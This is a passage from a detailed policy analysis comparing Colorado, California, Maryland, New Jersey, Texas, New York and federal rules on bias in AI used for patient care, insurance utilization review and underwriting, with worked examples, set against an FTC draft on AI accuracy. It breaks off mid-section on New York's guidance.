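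Even so, the draft overstates the 2024 Act when it describes a duty to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, even through a customer's foreseeable use. The Act required reasonable care to avoid unlawful impacts. For developers, this duty covered only foreseeable risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses," not from every use they could foresee.

The Act also required disclosure. A developer had to describe to its customers the measures it had taken against discrimination and publish a summary of how it managed the risk, though it could withhold trade secrets. The FTC's theory requires an undisclosed correction, but a company that followed the 2024 Act would have disclosed quite a lot.

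One clause does fit the FTC's complaint about ideology. It excluded from the definition of algorithmic discrimination the use of AI solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Critics can reasonably call that a preference, but the clause didn't require companies to do this.

The 2026 Act does not require a company to change an output or test for bias. People can have wrong personal data corrected, but the Act excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from this right. A human reviewer can overturn a decision, but the model's score stays the same. The section on records mentions "material mitigation changes" only as an example of what a company's records may include.

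That leaves fear of liability under older civil-rights law. Section 6-1-1707 doesn't define discrimination under that law or mention disparate impact. Whether an uneven result alone is enough for a plaintiff to win depends on the statute they sue under.

Instead of altering its product's outputs, a developer worried about liability can state clearly which uses the product is for, and so avoid liability for other uses. McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law* (2026) calls thorough documentation the key to the Act's liability shield.

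If fear of a lawsuit is enough to support the FTC's argument, the argument also applies to any state civil-rights law that lets someone sue over an automated decision, even in states without an AI act. President Trump's order asked the agency about state laws that "require alterations" to truthful outputs, and the 2026 Act doesn't seem to require any.

The FTC could answer that a law's incentives matter more than its wording. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests the agency might argue that laws like Colorado's make undisclosed distortion more likely, because developers may find the changes hard to disclose fully. Courts would have to decide whether that is enough to displace a state law. The claim about developers' behavior also needs evidence that they secretly make accurate models worse to avoid discrimination suits, which the draft's mostly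 hypothetical examples don't supply.

Other replies to the FTC have focused more on the agency's role than on the statute. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who commented on the draft, told Sequeira that the draft's real effect is "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* accepts that state AI laws raise free-speech problems, but urges the FTC to show restraint about its own authority under Section 5.

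### A triage model in a Colorado clinic

Suppose a supplier sells a Colorado clinic a model that ranks patients by how urgently they need to see a specialist. The clinic has 80 employees and bills electronically. The supplier hosts the software and so handles patient records. The FDA doesn't oversee the product. After a year, the clinic notices that the model ranks Black patients below white patients who are equally ill.

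If the 2024 Act had taken effect, the model would probably have counted as high-risk because it affects who gets care and how soon. The clinic would have needed a risk program and an impact assessment, and would have had to tell patients about the model. A clinic with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the program and the assessment if it met some other conditions, but it would still have had to use reasonable care. If the bias amounted to algorithmic discrimination, the clinic would have had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. Once the supplier received a credible report from the clinic, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other known customers. The supplier would very likely have retrained the model, and the clinic would have known why.

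Under the 2026 Act, the clinic is a covered entity and the supplier is its business associate, so neither has to test the model, report the bias or explain a ranking. The clinic must give patients the general notice about advanced technologies, which it can include in its existing notice of patient rights.

A patient harmed by a low ranking could still sue for discrimination under state law. If the patient won, the court could assign part of the fault to the supplier, because the clinic used the model for triage, as the supplier intended. The supplier couldn't rely on a contract term that made the clinic pay the supplier's share. It might therefore retrain the model before anyone sues. The Act wouldn't require it to tell the clinic, because it is exempt from the duty to give notice of material updates.

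This is about as close as the 2026 Act gets to the situation that worries the FTC, where a supplier corrects its model out of fear and tells nobody. But the Act doesn't require the supplier to keep quiet, so it could email the clinic about the change. The retrained model would also work better, since the old one ranked equally ill patients differently. If Colorado had not exempted health care, the supplier would have had to disclose the change.

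### The lawsuit and the pause in enforcement

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over the 2024 Act on 9 April 2026. PPC Land reports that the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the Act compelled developers to discriminate and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

Enforcement stopped three days later, but accounts differ on how. PPC Land describes a court order, which *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls a temporary restraining order. McDermott reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce either version. Both could be true if the court issued an order adopting an agreement between the parties. Arnold & Porter say the pause was not a ruling on the merits and happened because the legislature was likely to replace the law.

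McDermott reported that, as of 31 July 2026, the pause covered both Acts and would last until Weiser finished writing rules and the court decided whether to block enforcement for the rest of the case. The 2026 Act gives him until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review. The Act could therefore take effect that day with nobody enforcing its requirements for notices and explanations. But Weiser's promise covers only his own enforcement, so it wouldn't obviously stop a patient or policyholder from bringing a discrimination suit, and the pressure the FTC describes comes from those suits.

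## State rules on AI bias in patient care and coverage decisions

Colorado exempts most hospitals and health insurers from the main duties of its AI Act, but other states have rules that do apply to them. Most of these rules require a human to make the final decision, or a company to test its model or keep records, without pushing companies to change the model's output. A few do push for such changes, and only these could lead to the steering that worries the FTC. A federal civil-rights regulation also pushes hospitals to change what a model produces.

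### Where hospitals and insurers use AI

In patient care, AI mostly helps people make decisions. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) describes tools that help providers diagnose patients, estimate their health risks, choose medications and divide resources among them. A triage tool might rank people by how urgently they need to see a doctor. A risk score like the one in the extra-care program makes a prediction about each patient, and the hospital offers help to those who score above a cutoff.

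An August 2022 survey by California's attorney general found that hospitals had little insight into how suppliers of these tools modeled the data and relied on the suppliers' own assessments that the tools were unbiased, according to a California legislative analysis of a 2026 bill. A supplier could therefore correct a model, or leave it biased, without the hospital noticing.

Health insurers use AI in utilization review, the process of deciding, sometimes before treatment, whether care is medically necessary and will be paid for. Software can compare doctors' requests with clinical guidelines and flag those that don't seem to fit. Insurers save money when they refuse requests, which is probably why state legislators have focused on who is allowed to refuse them.

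Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counted over 280 health AI bills introduced in 2026, of which 33 had become law across 22 states. Many of the new laws are unrelated to bias, and several concern chatbots.

### California's rule on utilization review

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, applies to health plans and health insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software in utilization review, either directly or through another company. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

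An insurer must ensure that its use of the tool doesn't discriminate against patients, "directly or indirectly", in a way that breaks state or federal law. "Indirectly" seems broad enough to include proxies and perhaps disparate impact. But the clause covers only discrimination that another law already forbids, much as the word "unlawful" limited Colorado's 2024 Act.

SB 1120 also requires the tool to use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and not to rely solely on group data. It may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, because only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional can make that determination. It also must not harm the patient "directly or indirectly", but this duty is so broad that it's unclear what it adds.

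The clause most relevant to the FTC's argument requires an insurer to periodically review and revise its tool "to maximize accuracy and reliability". An insurer that made its tool less accurate to even out results between groups would violate the same statute it was trying to obey. *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the California Department of Insurance's guidance on SB 1120, describes this as a duty to maximize "accountability and reliability", which looks like a mistake.

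### One request under SB 1120

Suppose a 58-year-old man has a stroke, and his doctor asks his health plan to cover 20 days in a rehabilitation facility. The plan uses a tool that predicts how long each patient needs to stay. The tool's supplier trained it on stays that insurers had paid for.

The plan can ask the doctor only for information it reasonably needs. The tool must draw on the man's own record and on what his doctor reported. It would break the rule if it relied solely on a group dataset, for example by looking up the average stay for stroke patients of his age.

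The tool predicts 12 days, but it can't shorten the stay. A licensed reviewer must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The plan must decide within five business days of receiving the information, or within 72 hours if waiting would endanger him.

If the reviewer approves only 12 days, the plan must notify the doctor within 24 hours and the patient in writing within two business days. The letter must give the clinical reasons, describe the criteria and explain how to file a grievance. The doctor also gets the reviewer's name and direct phone number. SB 1120 doesn't list the tool's prediction among the letter's required contents.

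Some months later, the plan reviews the tool and finds that Black patients need more days of care than it predicts, while white patients don't. Insurers had paid for shorter stays for Black patients, so the tool learned to predict the days patients received rather than the days they needed. If the discrimination is unlawful, the plan has to stop it. Even if no other law forbids it, the accuracy duty requires the plan to revise the tool because its predictions are wrong.

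The supplier could retrain the tool on how long patients took to recover. Adding three days to every Black patient's prediction might also reduce the error, but it could violate SB 1120's ban on direct discrimination.

The plan must disclose in its written policies how it uses and oversees the tool. It files these policies with the state and must show them to any patient, doctor or member of the public who asks. This duty is general, so a plan might meet it without describing a particular retraining, and the patient may never learn of the correction. But as with the extra-care program, nobody promised him anything about the tool, and the supplier hasn't misled the plan that ordered the correction.

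The case is harder if the difference between groups is real. Older stroke patients may need longer stays than younger ones, and a tool that predicts this may be working correctly. SB 1120 doesn't require equal predictions for every age group, and making them equal would conflict with the accuracy duty. A plan might do so anyway if it fears a discrimination suit more than a regulator's criticism of its accuracy. The FTC worries about this behavior, but SB 1120 gives the plan a legal reason to avoid it.

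### Maryland's quarterly reviews

Maryland's HB 820 closely follows SB 1120. The Maryland law is Chapter 747 of 2025 and has an effective date of 1 October 2025 (Maryland General Assembly, 2025). The version that the House passed requires insurers to ensure that a tool's use doesn't "result in unfair discrimination" that federal or state law prohibits (Maryland General Assembly, *House Bill 820*, 2025). In insurance law, unfair discrimination means treating people with similar risk differently, or using a trait or proxy that the law forbids.

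The phrase "result in" covers outcomes, so an insurer couldn't defend itself just by showing that its tool never used race. But like California, Maryland relies on other laws to define which outcomes are illegal. The House version also has the same accuracy duty, with a review at least quarterly, and prohibits tools from denying, delaying or modifying care.

Maryland requires more reporting than California. Under the House version, insurers must tell the state each quarter whether they used AI in each decision against a patient. According to Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, they must also submit written policies on AI use and make their tools available for audit. A regulator reading the quarterly reports might notice if refusals suddenly changed after a correction, though insurers don't have to explain the change in their reports.

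### New Jersey's test for disparate impact

New Jersey has no law specifically on AI in health care, but its Law Against Discrimination covers places open to the public, including hospitals and clinics, and applies to the software they use. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in force since 15 December 2025, set out how someone can prove a disparate impact case. The rules' AI examples concern hiring, but the same test applies to hospitals. Health insurers are less clearly covered, because the rules don't name them.

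A patient must first show, with real data, that the hospital's practice harms a protected group disproportionately, but does not have to prove that the hospital meant to discriminate. The hospital can then defend the practice as necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest", which must be genuine and central to its work. If the hospital succeeds, the patient can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest.

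In the extra-care program, predicting illness instead of cost is an obvious alternative, so New Jersey's test would push the hospital toward a more accurate model.

The legal test is whether an alternative would achieve the same interest, but the rules don't specify how well it must do so. Suppose a second model halves the racial gap but misses slightly more of the sickest patients. Whether a hospital must switch to that model depends on a "case-specific, fact-based inquiry", and a cautious hospital might switch to avoid that inquiry. The rules don't require it to announce the switch. This is probably the FTC's best example among the state rules already in force.

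A hospital's supplier is less likely to make such a change secretly. If a product causes a disparate impact, the hospital must take reasonable steps to make sure it complies with New Jersey law, so the hospital has good reason to ask what the supplier tested and changed. According to the Division's guidance, a court may also consider whether the hospital tested its tool for bias or looked at alternatives.

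The guidance also gives an example from taxation. An Internal Revenue Service tool that predicted who had misreported their taxes disproportionately selected Black people and people with lower incomes for audits. A redesigned tool that predicted how much tax people had underreported selected more people with higher incomes and more people who weren't Black. Both tools could have been accurate, but they predicted different things, and the agency had to decide which mattered to it.

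One clause in New Jersey's rules supports the FTC's complaint about ideology. It lets a hospital defend a practice by citing an interest in "achieving diversity" or in improving access for underserved members of a protected group. A hospital that adjusted its rankings for that reason, while telling doctors that the rankings reflected only medical need, would fit the draft's theory quite well. But the rules don't require hospitals to pursue that interest.

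### California's new duty to reduce bias

California's SB 503 comes closer to requiring a different output. It became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 503*, 2026), and new California statutes usually take effect the following January. The version in AGORA's *California SB 503* (2025) covers AI that supports clinical decisions or the allocation of health care resources. It requires developers and deployers to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts in the system's outputs" and to mitigate that risk. Deployers must also monitor those systems and take reasonable steps against bias.

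A hospital can sometimes mitigate a model's bias without changing the model, such as by training nurses to be skeptical of its score for certain patients or by no longer using the score for them. A developer has fewer options because it doesn't control how hospital staff use the model. If the model's outputs are biased, the developer will often have to change them or tell customers to use the product differently.

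ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobbying group, asked the governor to veto SB 503. It objected that the bill defines a biased impact as an adverse impact on "an individual", including worse care or outcomes, whereas other California laws compare groups. Outcomes vary for many clinical reasons, so one patient's bad result can't show that a model is biased. The criticism is reasonable if the definition covers any bad outcome, but ATA Action's quotation omits some words, which may tie the harm to a protected trait.

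A vague definition of bias would help the FTC's case, because a developer unsure of what counts might change its model more than necessary, and "reasonable efforts" gives it only some protection. But the August 2026 version of SB 503 required developers to document known or foreseeable risks of bias and their "efforts to mitigate those risks" so that customers could understand and monitor the outputs, according to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. A developer that followed this rule would not be hiding its correction from the hospital.

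### Texas and the laws about human reviewers

By contrast, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact isn't enough by itself to prove intent. The Act therefore doesn't require a hospital to correct a model that accidentally underestimates Black patients' needs, so it creates little of the pressure that the FTC describes. Those patients also have no remedy under the Act unless someone can show that the hospital or its supplier intended the result.

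Texas is stricter about who decides on coverage. According to the American Medical Association, the state's SB 815 bars utilization reviewers from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Reviewers can still use AI for administrative work and fraud detection.

Most of the new state laws on coverage resemble SB 815 more than SB 503. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed such laws in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. All of them prevent an algorithm from making the final decision to deny coverage. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama were in force by October. Three more take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's law takes effect a year later.

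The state laws vary in their details. Alabama requires insurers to disclose their use of AI and to account for the patient's clinical circumstances in their decisions, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). In Utah, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, a person who denies coverage for a treatment must exercise independent medical judgment, and insurers must disclose their AI use to the state and on their websites. Some of these laws may also repeat California's ban on discrimination, but their common purpose is to keep a person responsible for denials.

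### Which duties could change an output

The main duties fall into four groups. The table includes the federal Section 1557 rule for comparison. A dash means the measure isn't mainly about that duty.

| Measure | Change the output | Test the model | Keep a human decision-maker | Give notice or keep records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | If it is inaccurate or discriminates unlawfully | Periodic review | Yes | Written policies, open to audit |
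| Maryland HB 820 | If it is inaccurate or discriminates unlawfully | Review at least quarterly | Yes | Written policies, audits, quarterly reports |
| New Jersey rules | If the practice fails the disparate-impact test | Testing counts as evidence | – | – |
| California SB 503 | Reasonable efforts to reduce biased impacts | Identify and monitor risky systems | – | Documents for customers |
| Texas AI Act | Only to avoid intentional discrimination | – | – | – |
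| Texas SB 815 | – | – | Yes | Open to audit |
| Alabama SB 63 | – | – | Yes | Disclosure of AI use |
| Utah SB 319 | – | – | Yes | Disclosure to the state and online |
| Federal Section 1557 rule | Reasonable efforts to reduce risk | Identify tools that use protected traits | – | – |

A human reviewer can overrule a model without altering it, and a notice discloses information about the model. Testing puts more pressure on a company to change its model, because once the company finds a problem, leaving the model as it is becomes harder to defend. But the test doesn't determine the remedy, and the same data could show that a proposed correction would make the model worse.

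The state rules that could lead companies to change a model's output also limit how they might change it. California's SB 1120 and Maryland's law require accuracy as well as nondiscrimination. SB 503 requires documentation as well as bias mitigation. New Jersey requires neither accuracy nor documentation, but it lets a hospital keep a model it needs if no less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. None of these rules requires a company to make a model less accurate or to hide what it changed, so the FTC has to base its argument on how companies might respond to them.

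### The federal rule on patient care tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools".

The definition covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. The California Department of Insurance adds that HHS meant to include tools for utilization review and prior authorization. Section 1557 can apply to hospitals, clinics, nursing homes, health insurers and state Medicaid agencies, according to another analysis for the California Legislature.

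These organizations must not discriminate through their use of such tools. They also have an "ongoing duty", according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 503, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination.

The specific federal duty to look for and reduce the risk of discrimination clearly covers the old kidney formula, which adjusted results for Black patients. It doesn't seem to cover the extra-care program, which didn't use race as an input, though the general ban on discrimination still applies to the program. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says that federal law already requires what SB 503 would ask of providers. That is largely true for tools that use protected traits as inputs, but SB 503's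 wording on biased outputs goes further, and the bill also places duties on developers.

The federal regulation, section 92.210, was still in force in June 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rules to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) published HHS's list of the affected provisions on 2 June, and 92.210 isn't on it. HHS stated that the other provisions "remain in force", and HHS (2026) described the core protections as still in effect. It is unclear how vigorously HHS will enforce them, since other federal agencies have stepped back from disparate-impact cases.

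### If two federal duties conflict

Suppose a Texas hospital that receives federal money finds a race adjustment in one of its tools. State law may not require a correction, because nobody intended any harm, but the federal regulation requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. The hospital asks the supplier to remove the adjustment. The supplier removes it for all its customers without telling the others, and continues to advertise the tool as accurate. Under the draft's theory, the FTC might investigate whether the supplier deceived the other customers.

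The FTC's argument that Section 5 overrides conflicting state laws doesn't apply to Section 1557, because both are federal statutes, and courts generally try to read federal statutes so that people can obey both. The HHS regulation also carries more legal weight than the FTC's draft. HHS adopted the regulation through formal rulemaking and can enforce it, whereas the FTC's statement would bind no one even in final form. A hospital therefore couldn't safely rely on the draft as a reason to ignore the regulation.

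The hospital can satisfy both agencies by correcting the tool and having the supplier disclose the change. Arnold & Porter report that the FTC accepts truthful statements about a model's aims as a way to avoid liability. Disclosure would work just as well for a correction that California or New Jersey had prompted. If the FTC accepts disclosure for the federal duty, it would need a good reason to treat a similar state duty as a conflict.

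The federal duty also affects what a hospital can reasonably expect from its supplier. A hospital that is legally required to look for bias has little reason to be surprised if its supplier has removed some. The FTC could reply that a hospital may expect its supplier to remove errors but not to equalize results between groups. That distinction is fair, so whether a change should surprise the hospital depends on what the supplier changed.

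California's SB 1120 requires insurers to apply their utilization-review tools fairly, "including in accordance with" HHS regulations, and the California Department of Insurance concludes that section 92.210 of those regulations applies to such tools. An insurer that reduces bias to comply with this requirement may therefore be doing what federal law already requires. If HHS repealed section 92.210, that overlap would disappear, but SB 1120 would still forbid discrimination that other laws make illegal.

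## State rules on AI bias in insurance underwriting and pricing

The FTC's objection applies better to insurance than to patient care. When a hospital's model underestimates how ill Black patients are, the bias is an error, and fixing it improves the model. An insurer's model can predict claims quite accurately and still produce higher average prices for Black customers, so a rule against that gap might make the insurer give up some accuracy. Colorado and New York have gone furthest toward such a rule, but Colorado never adopted the test that would have forced insurers to change their models, and New York's version is only guidance. Nearly half the states have adopted a bulletin that mostly calls for good internal controls.

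### How a model sets a price

An insurer must estimate a customer's future losses before setting a price. It uses records of past customers to fit a model that relates what it knew about them at the start to the claims they later made. If 5 in 100 drivers of a certain type make a claim each year, and the average claim costs $6,000, the expected cost of insuring one such driver is $300 a year. The insurer then adds its expenses and a profit margin.

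Car insurers often turn the model into a base price and a set of multipliers. Suppose the base price is $600, poor credit multiplies it by 1.3, and low mileage multiplies it by 0.9. A driver with poor credit and low mileage pays $702. If the insurer stops using credit, it has to recalculate the other multipliers and the base price so that premiums still cover claims. Drivers with good credit will probably pay more.

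Life insurers use models to estimate how likely an applicant is to die while the policy lasts, then use the estimate to set a price or refuse cover. They have long relied on age, tobacco use and medical history, and some now add external consumer data (information from outside the application, such as credit or purchase records).

*Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) collects surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. In 2021, 40% of the car insurers that responded were using, planning to use, or exploring AI to set rates. Among home insurers that responded in 2023, the share was 46% for setting rates and 62% for underwriting. These shares are probably higher now. The figures for life insurers are hard to use because the article lists 94 companies with any interest in AI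 but 121 with an interest in AI for underwriting.

### What insurance law means by unfair discrimination

Underwriters mainly sort customers by risk, so insurance law can't forbid treating customers differently. The traditional rule is that people with the same expected costs should pay the same price. An insurer may charge a 19-year-old driver more than a 45-year-old because 19-year-olds crash more often, but it unfairly discriminates if it charges two equally risky drivers different prices.

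There are practical reasons to let insurers make accurate distinctions. If one company charged everybody the same, its low-risk customers could get a better price elsewhere, and the company would have to raise its price for those who stayed. A company that badly underestimated its risks might also run out of money to pay claims.

States ban some variables even if they predict losses. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, many states bar insurers from using protected traits directly in rate-setting models, and many also prohibit the intentional use of proxies. The banned traits vary by state and type of insurance. Life insurers, for example, commonly use sex to set rates.

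California is deciding whether to ban another variable, marital status, from car insurance pricing. *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed the ban in September 2026. Under Proposition 103, rates are based on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, along with optional factors that the commissioner can approve if they are related to the risk of loss. Marital status has been an optional factor since 1996. Lara says it has nothing to do with how someone drives. But the state could approve only factors related to losses, so marital status presumably had some predictive value, and Lara's objection seems to be partly about whether it is an acceptable basis for setting prices.

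A ban like this changes a pricing model's output for a reason other than accuracy. But the ban is a public regulation, and regulators have been making such choices for decades, so a customer has little reason to expect her premium to reflect everything that might predict her claims.

### Why health insurance is mostly a separate case

The Affordable Care Act largely ended medical underwriting for people who buy their own health insurance and for small employers. Since 2014, insurers in those markets have had to accept applicants whatever their health, and can vary premiums only by age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered. They therefore cannot lawfully use a model that predicts an applicant's medical bills to set her premium.

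The disputes over underwriting and pricing therefore mostly concern life, car and home insurance. Health insurers still use models in utilization review, marketing and claims, and Colorado's insurance statute covers those uses too.

### Colorado's SB 21-169

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* became law on 6 July 2021, three years before the state passed its first AI Act. It forbids insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex, disability, religion or several other traits at every stage of the business, from marketing to claims.

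Under the statute, an insurer's use of external consumer data, or of a model built on such data, is unfair discrimination if it meets three conditions. The data or model must be correlated with a protected trait, its use must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and that outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes the insurer's losses and costs.

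That last condition narrows the definition considerably. Suppose an insurer's use of credit scores raises Black drivers' average premium by 12%. If their claims also cost about 12% more, the insurer probably hasn't broken the law. But if their claims cost only 5% more, losses don't explain most of the increase, and the insurer may have broken the law. Removing the unexplained part would bring prices closer to costs. "Reasonable" is vague, but the definition doesn't obviously require insurers to sacrifice accuracy.

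ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) describes this definition as a departure from how people have historically understood unfair discrimination. It is a departure because disparate impact can now count against an insurer, but it is a smaller one than it looks because the insurer can still argue that the disparity reflects differences in losses.

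SB 21-169 also lets life insurers keep using traditional underwriting information, including medical, family-history and occupational information, that has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality. They don't have to test it unless they put it into a model that also uses external data. The law doesn't require insurers to ask customers for their race.

The confidentiality clause helps the FTC more than the definition does. Documents that an insurer gives the state under this law are exempt from public-records requests, and people who sue the insurer can't obtain them from the state or use them as evidence. The commissioner can publish aggregated data but needs the insurer's written consent to release anything else. An insurer could correct its model and report the correction to the state without its customers knowing, although the statute doesn't stop the insurer from telling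 them.

### Regulation 10-1-1 and its extension to car and health insurers

SB 21-169 leaves the details to the insurance commissioner. The Colorado Division of Insurance first issued Regulation 10-1-1 for life insurers, effective 14 November 2023. According to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the Division proposed a broader version in December 2024 and adopted it on 20 August 2025.

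The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which took effect on 15 October 2025, extended the state's rules to car insurers and health plans, but not to home insurers. Under the statute, home insurers are subject only to the general ban, but they also face lawsuits under other laws. Cole and colleagues describe a class action in which Black State Farm customers blame the company's algorithms, rather than deliberate prejudice, for racial disparities in how it handled claims.

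Most of Regulation 10-1-1 is about governance. If an insurer uses external consumer data, its board or a board committee must oversee that use. The insurer must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, including each version, and explain in writing why it made any material change. It remains responsible for models it gets from suppliers. Each year it sends the Division a report of at most ten pages, in which an officer attests that the company complies. The first reports from car insurers and health plans were due on 1 July 2026.

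These duties would leave a good record of any bias correction, and they give an insurer a strong reason to ask its supplier what has changed. The insurer must also have a complaints process that gives people the information they need to act on an adverse decision, but it doesn't have to announce changes to its model.

One passage does concern the model's output. It requires an insurer to have policies and controls designed to find out whether its models might discriminate by race, and to remediate unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". Whether an insurer would have to change a model under this passage depends on the Division's testing requirements.

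### Colorado's test for life insurers, with invented figures

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* applied to life insurers that used external consumer data in underwriting. The Division released a proposed test on 27 September 2023 and took comments until 26 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023).

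Suppose such an insurer has decided 11,000 applications with the help of a credit-based score. It has never asked applicants for their race, so it first has to estimate it. The proposed rule prescribed a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's first name, surname and location. It combines how common the names are in each racial group with the makeup of the neighborhood. The method will put some people in the wrong group, such as a woman who took her husband's surname, so the insurer is comparing estimated groups. Here it estimates that 10,000 applicants are White and 1,000 are Black. (The rule also covered Hispanic and Asian Pacific Islander applicants.)

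The insurer approved 80% of the White applicants and 72% of the Black applicants. Ordinary factors, such as a difference in age, might explain some of that gap. The insurer therefore runs a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the chance of approval. The model may account for age, gender, tobacco use, the type of policy and the amount of coverage. Suppose this reduces the gap from 8 percentage points to 6.5.

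The insurer must investigate further only if the gap passes two thresholds:

1. The gap must be statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. That means a gap this large would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time if race made no difference.
2. The gap must be at least 5 percentage points.

This insurer's gap meets both conditions for further testing. A company with a tenth as many applicants might not have to investigate the same gap. With 1,000 White and 100 Black applicants, a simple comparison of 80% and 72% gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is not statistically significant, so the testing would end there. However, the rule added new applications to the data each year, so a persistent gap could become significant later.

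The rule treated premiums similarly. It required further testing if a group paid at least 5% more than the average for all policies and its rates differed significantly from those of White policyholders. For example, if an insurer charged an average of $1.50 per $1,000 of cover but charged Black policyholders $1.60, they would pay $800 a year for a $500,000 policy instead of $750. That difference is nearly 7%, which is above the 5% threshold.

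The insurer next looks for the variables responsible. It runs the approval regression with all its underwriting variables, traditional and external, then runs it again with estimated race added. It compares each external variable's coefficient in the two runs. The coefficient measures how strongly that variable is linked to approval when the others stay the same. Suppose the coefficient for home ownership is 0.15 both times, while the coefficient for the credit-based score is 0.40 without race and 0.31 with it. Home ownership passes because its coefficient did not change. The credit score's coefficient fell because some of its apparent influence was really a link with race. The rule deemed such a variable, and any model using it, unfairly discriminatory.

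The insurer must now "immediately take reasonable steps" to remediate the problem, and test again to show that the remedy worked. The rule didn't specify a remedy, so the insurer could drop the credit score, give it less weight or replace it. Suppose it drops the score and reruns its old applications through the new model. It would approve 79% of White applicants and 75% of Black applicants, and the adjusted gap would fall below 5 points. 30 more Black applicants and 100 fewer White applicants would get a policy than before. The insurer reports the test results and the remedy to the Division.

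### What the test didn't measure

The proposed test used SB 21-169's definition of unfair discrimination but did not include its last condition, which is that the gap exceeds what the insurer's losses would justify. The regressions explain the insurer's decisions and don't use data on who died, so they can't show how well the credit score predicted deaths.

The FTC's best argument would rest on this gap between the statute and the test. Suppose low credit scores predict early death even after the insurer has considered applicants' medical history, and Black applicants have lower scores on average. SB 21-169 might well allow the insurer to keep using the score, even though its model would have failed the test. Dropping the score to pass could make the model less accurate, depending on how well its other variables made up for the loss.

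The last stage also had no threshold, so a variable failed if there was "any" difference between the two coefficients. In real data, adding a variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients a little. Read literally, the rule would have failed almost every external variable at any insurer that reached this stage. The Division might have fixed this in a final version, perhaps by ignoring small differences.

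If Colorado had adopted the test as written, the FTC would have had a much better example than the state's AI Act, although the test still would not have required secrecy.

### Colorado never adopted the test

The proposed rule would have required the first test reports by 1 April 2024, but the Division didn't adopt it. By July that year, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) was commenting on an alternative from the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade group. The Division was also working on a test for car insurance, and the Academy's *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025) shows that in April 2025 the Division was still deciding what data to collect.

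Life insurers asked the Colorado Division of Insurance how to report on a test that did not exist. The Division answered in a bulletin, which it updated in October 2025. *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) told life insurers to leave the test out of their reports for 2024 and 2025 but to expect to include it after that. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the Division still had no testing rule for life, car or health insurers, and it extended the waiver for all three until it adopts one. It appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

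The duty to remediate in Regulation 10-1-1 therefore cannot yet take effect, because it applies to discrimination found through tests that the Division has yet to establish. An insurer that finds unfair discrimination through its own testing still has a legal reason to fix it, since SB 21-169 prohibits the discrimination itself, but it has no official threshold to meet. A cautious insurer might respond by removing more variables than the law requires, as the FTC fears. Another might choose not to test thoroughly.

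### New York's three steps

On 11 July 2024 the New York Department of Financial Services, the state's insurance regulator, issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on AI and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2024), the letter applies to all insurers authorized to write insurance in New York, including health maintenance organizations.

*What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024) describes the sequence of questions that the letter sets out. The same life insurer and its credit-based score can serve as an example.

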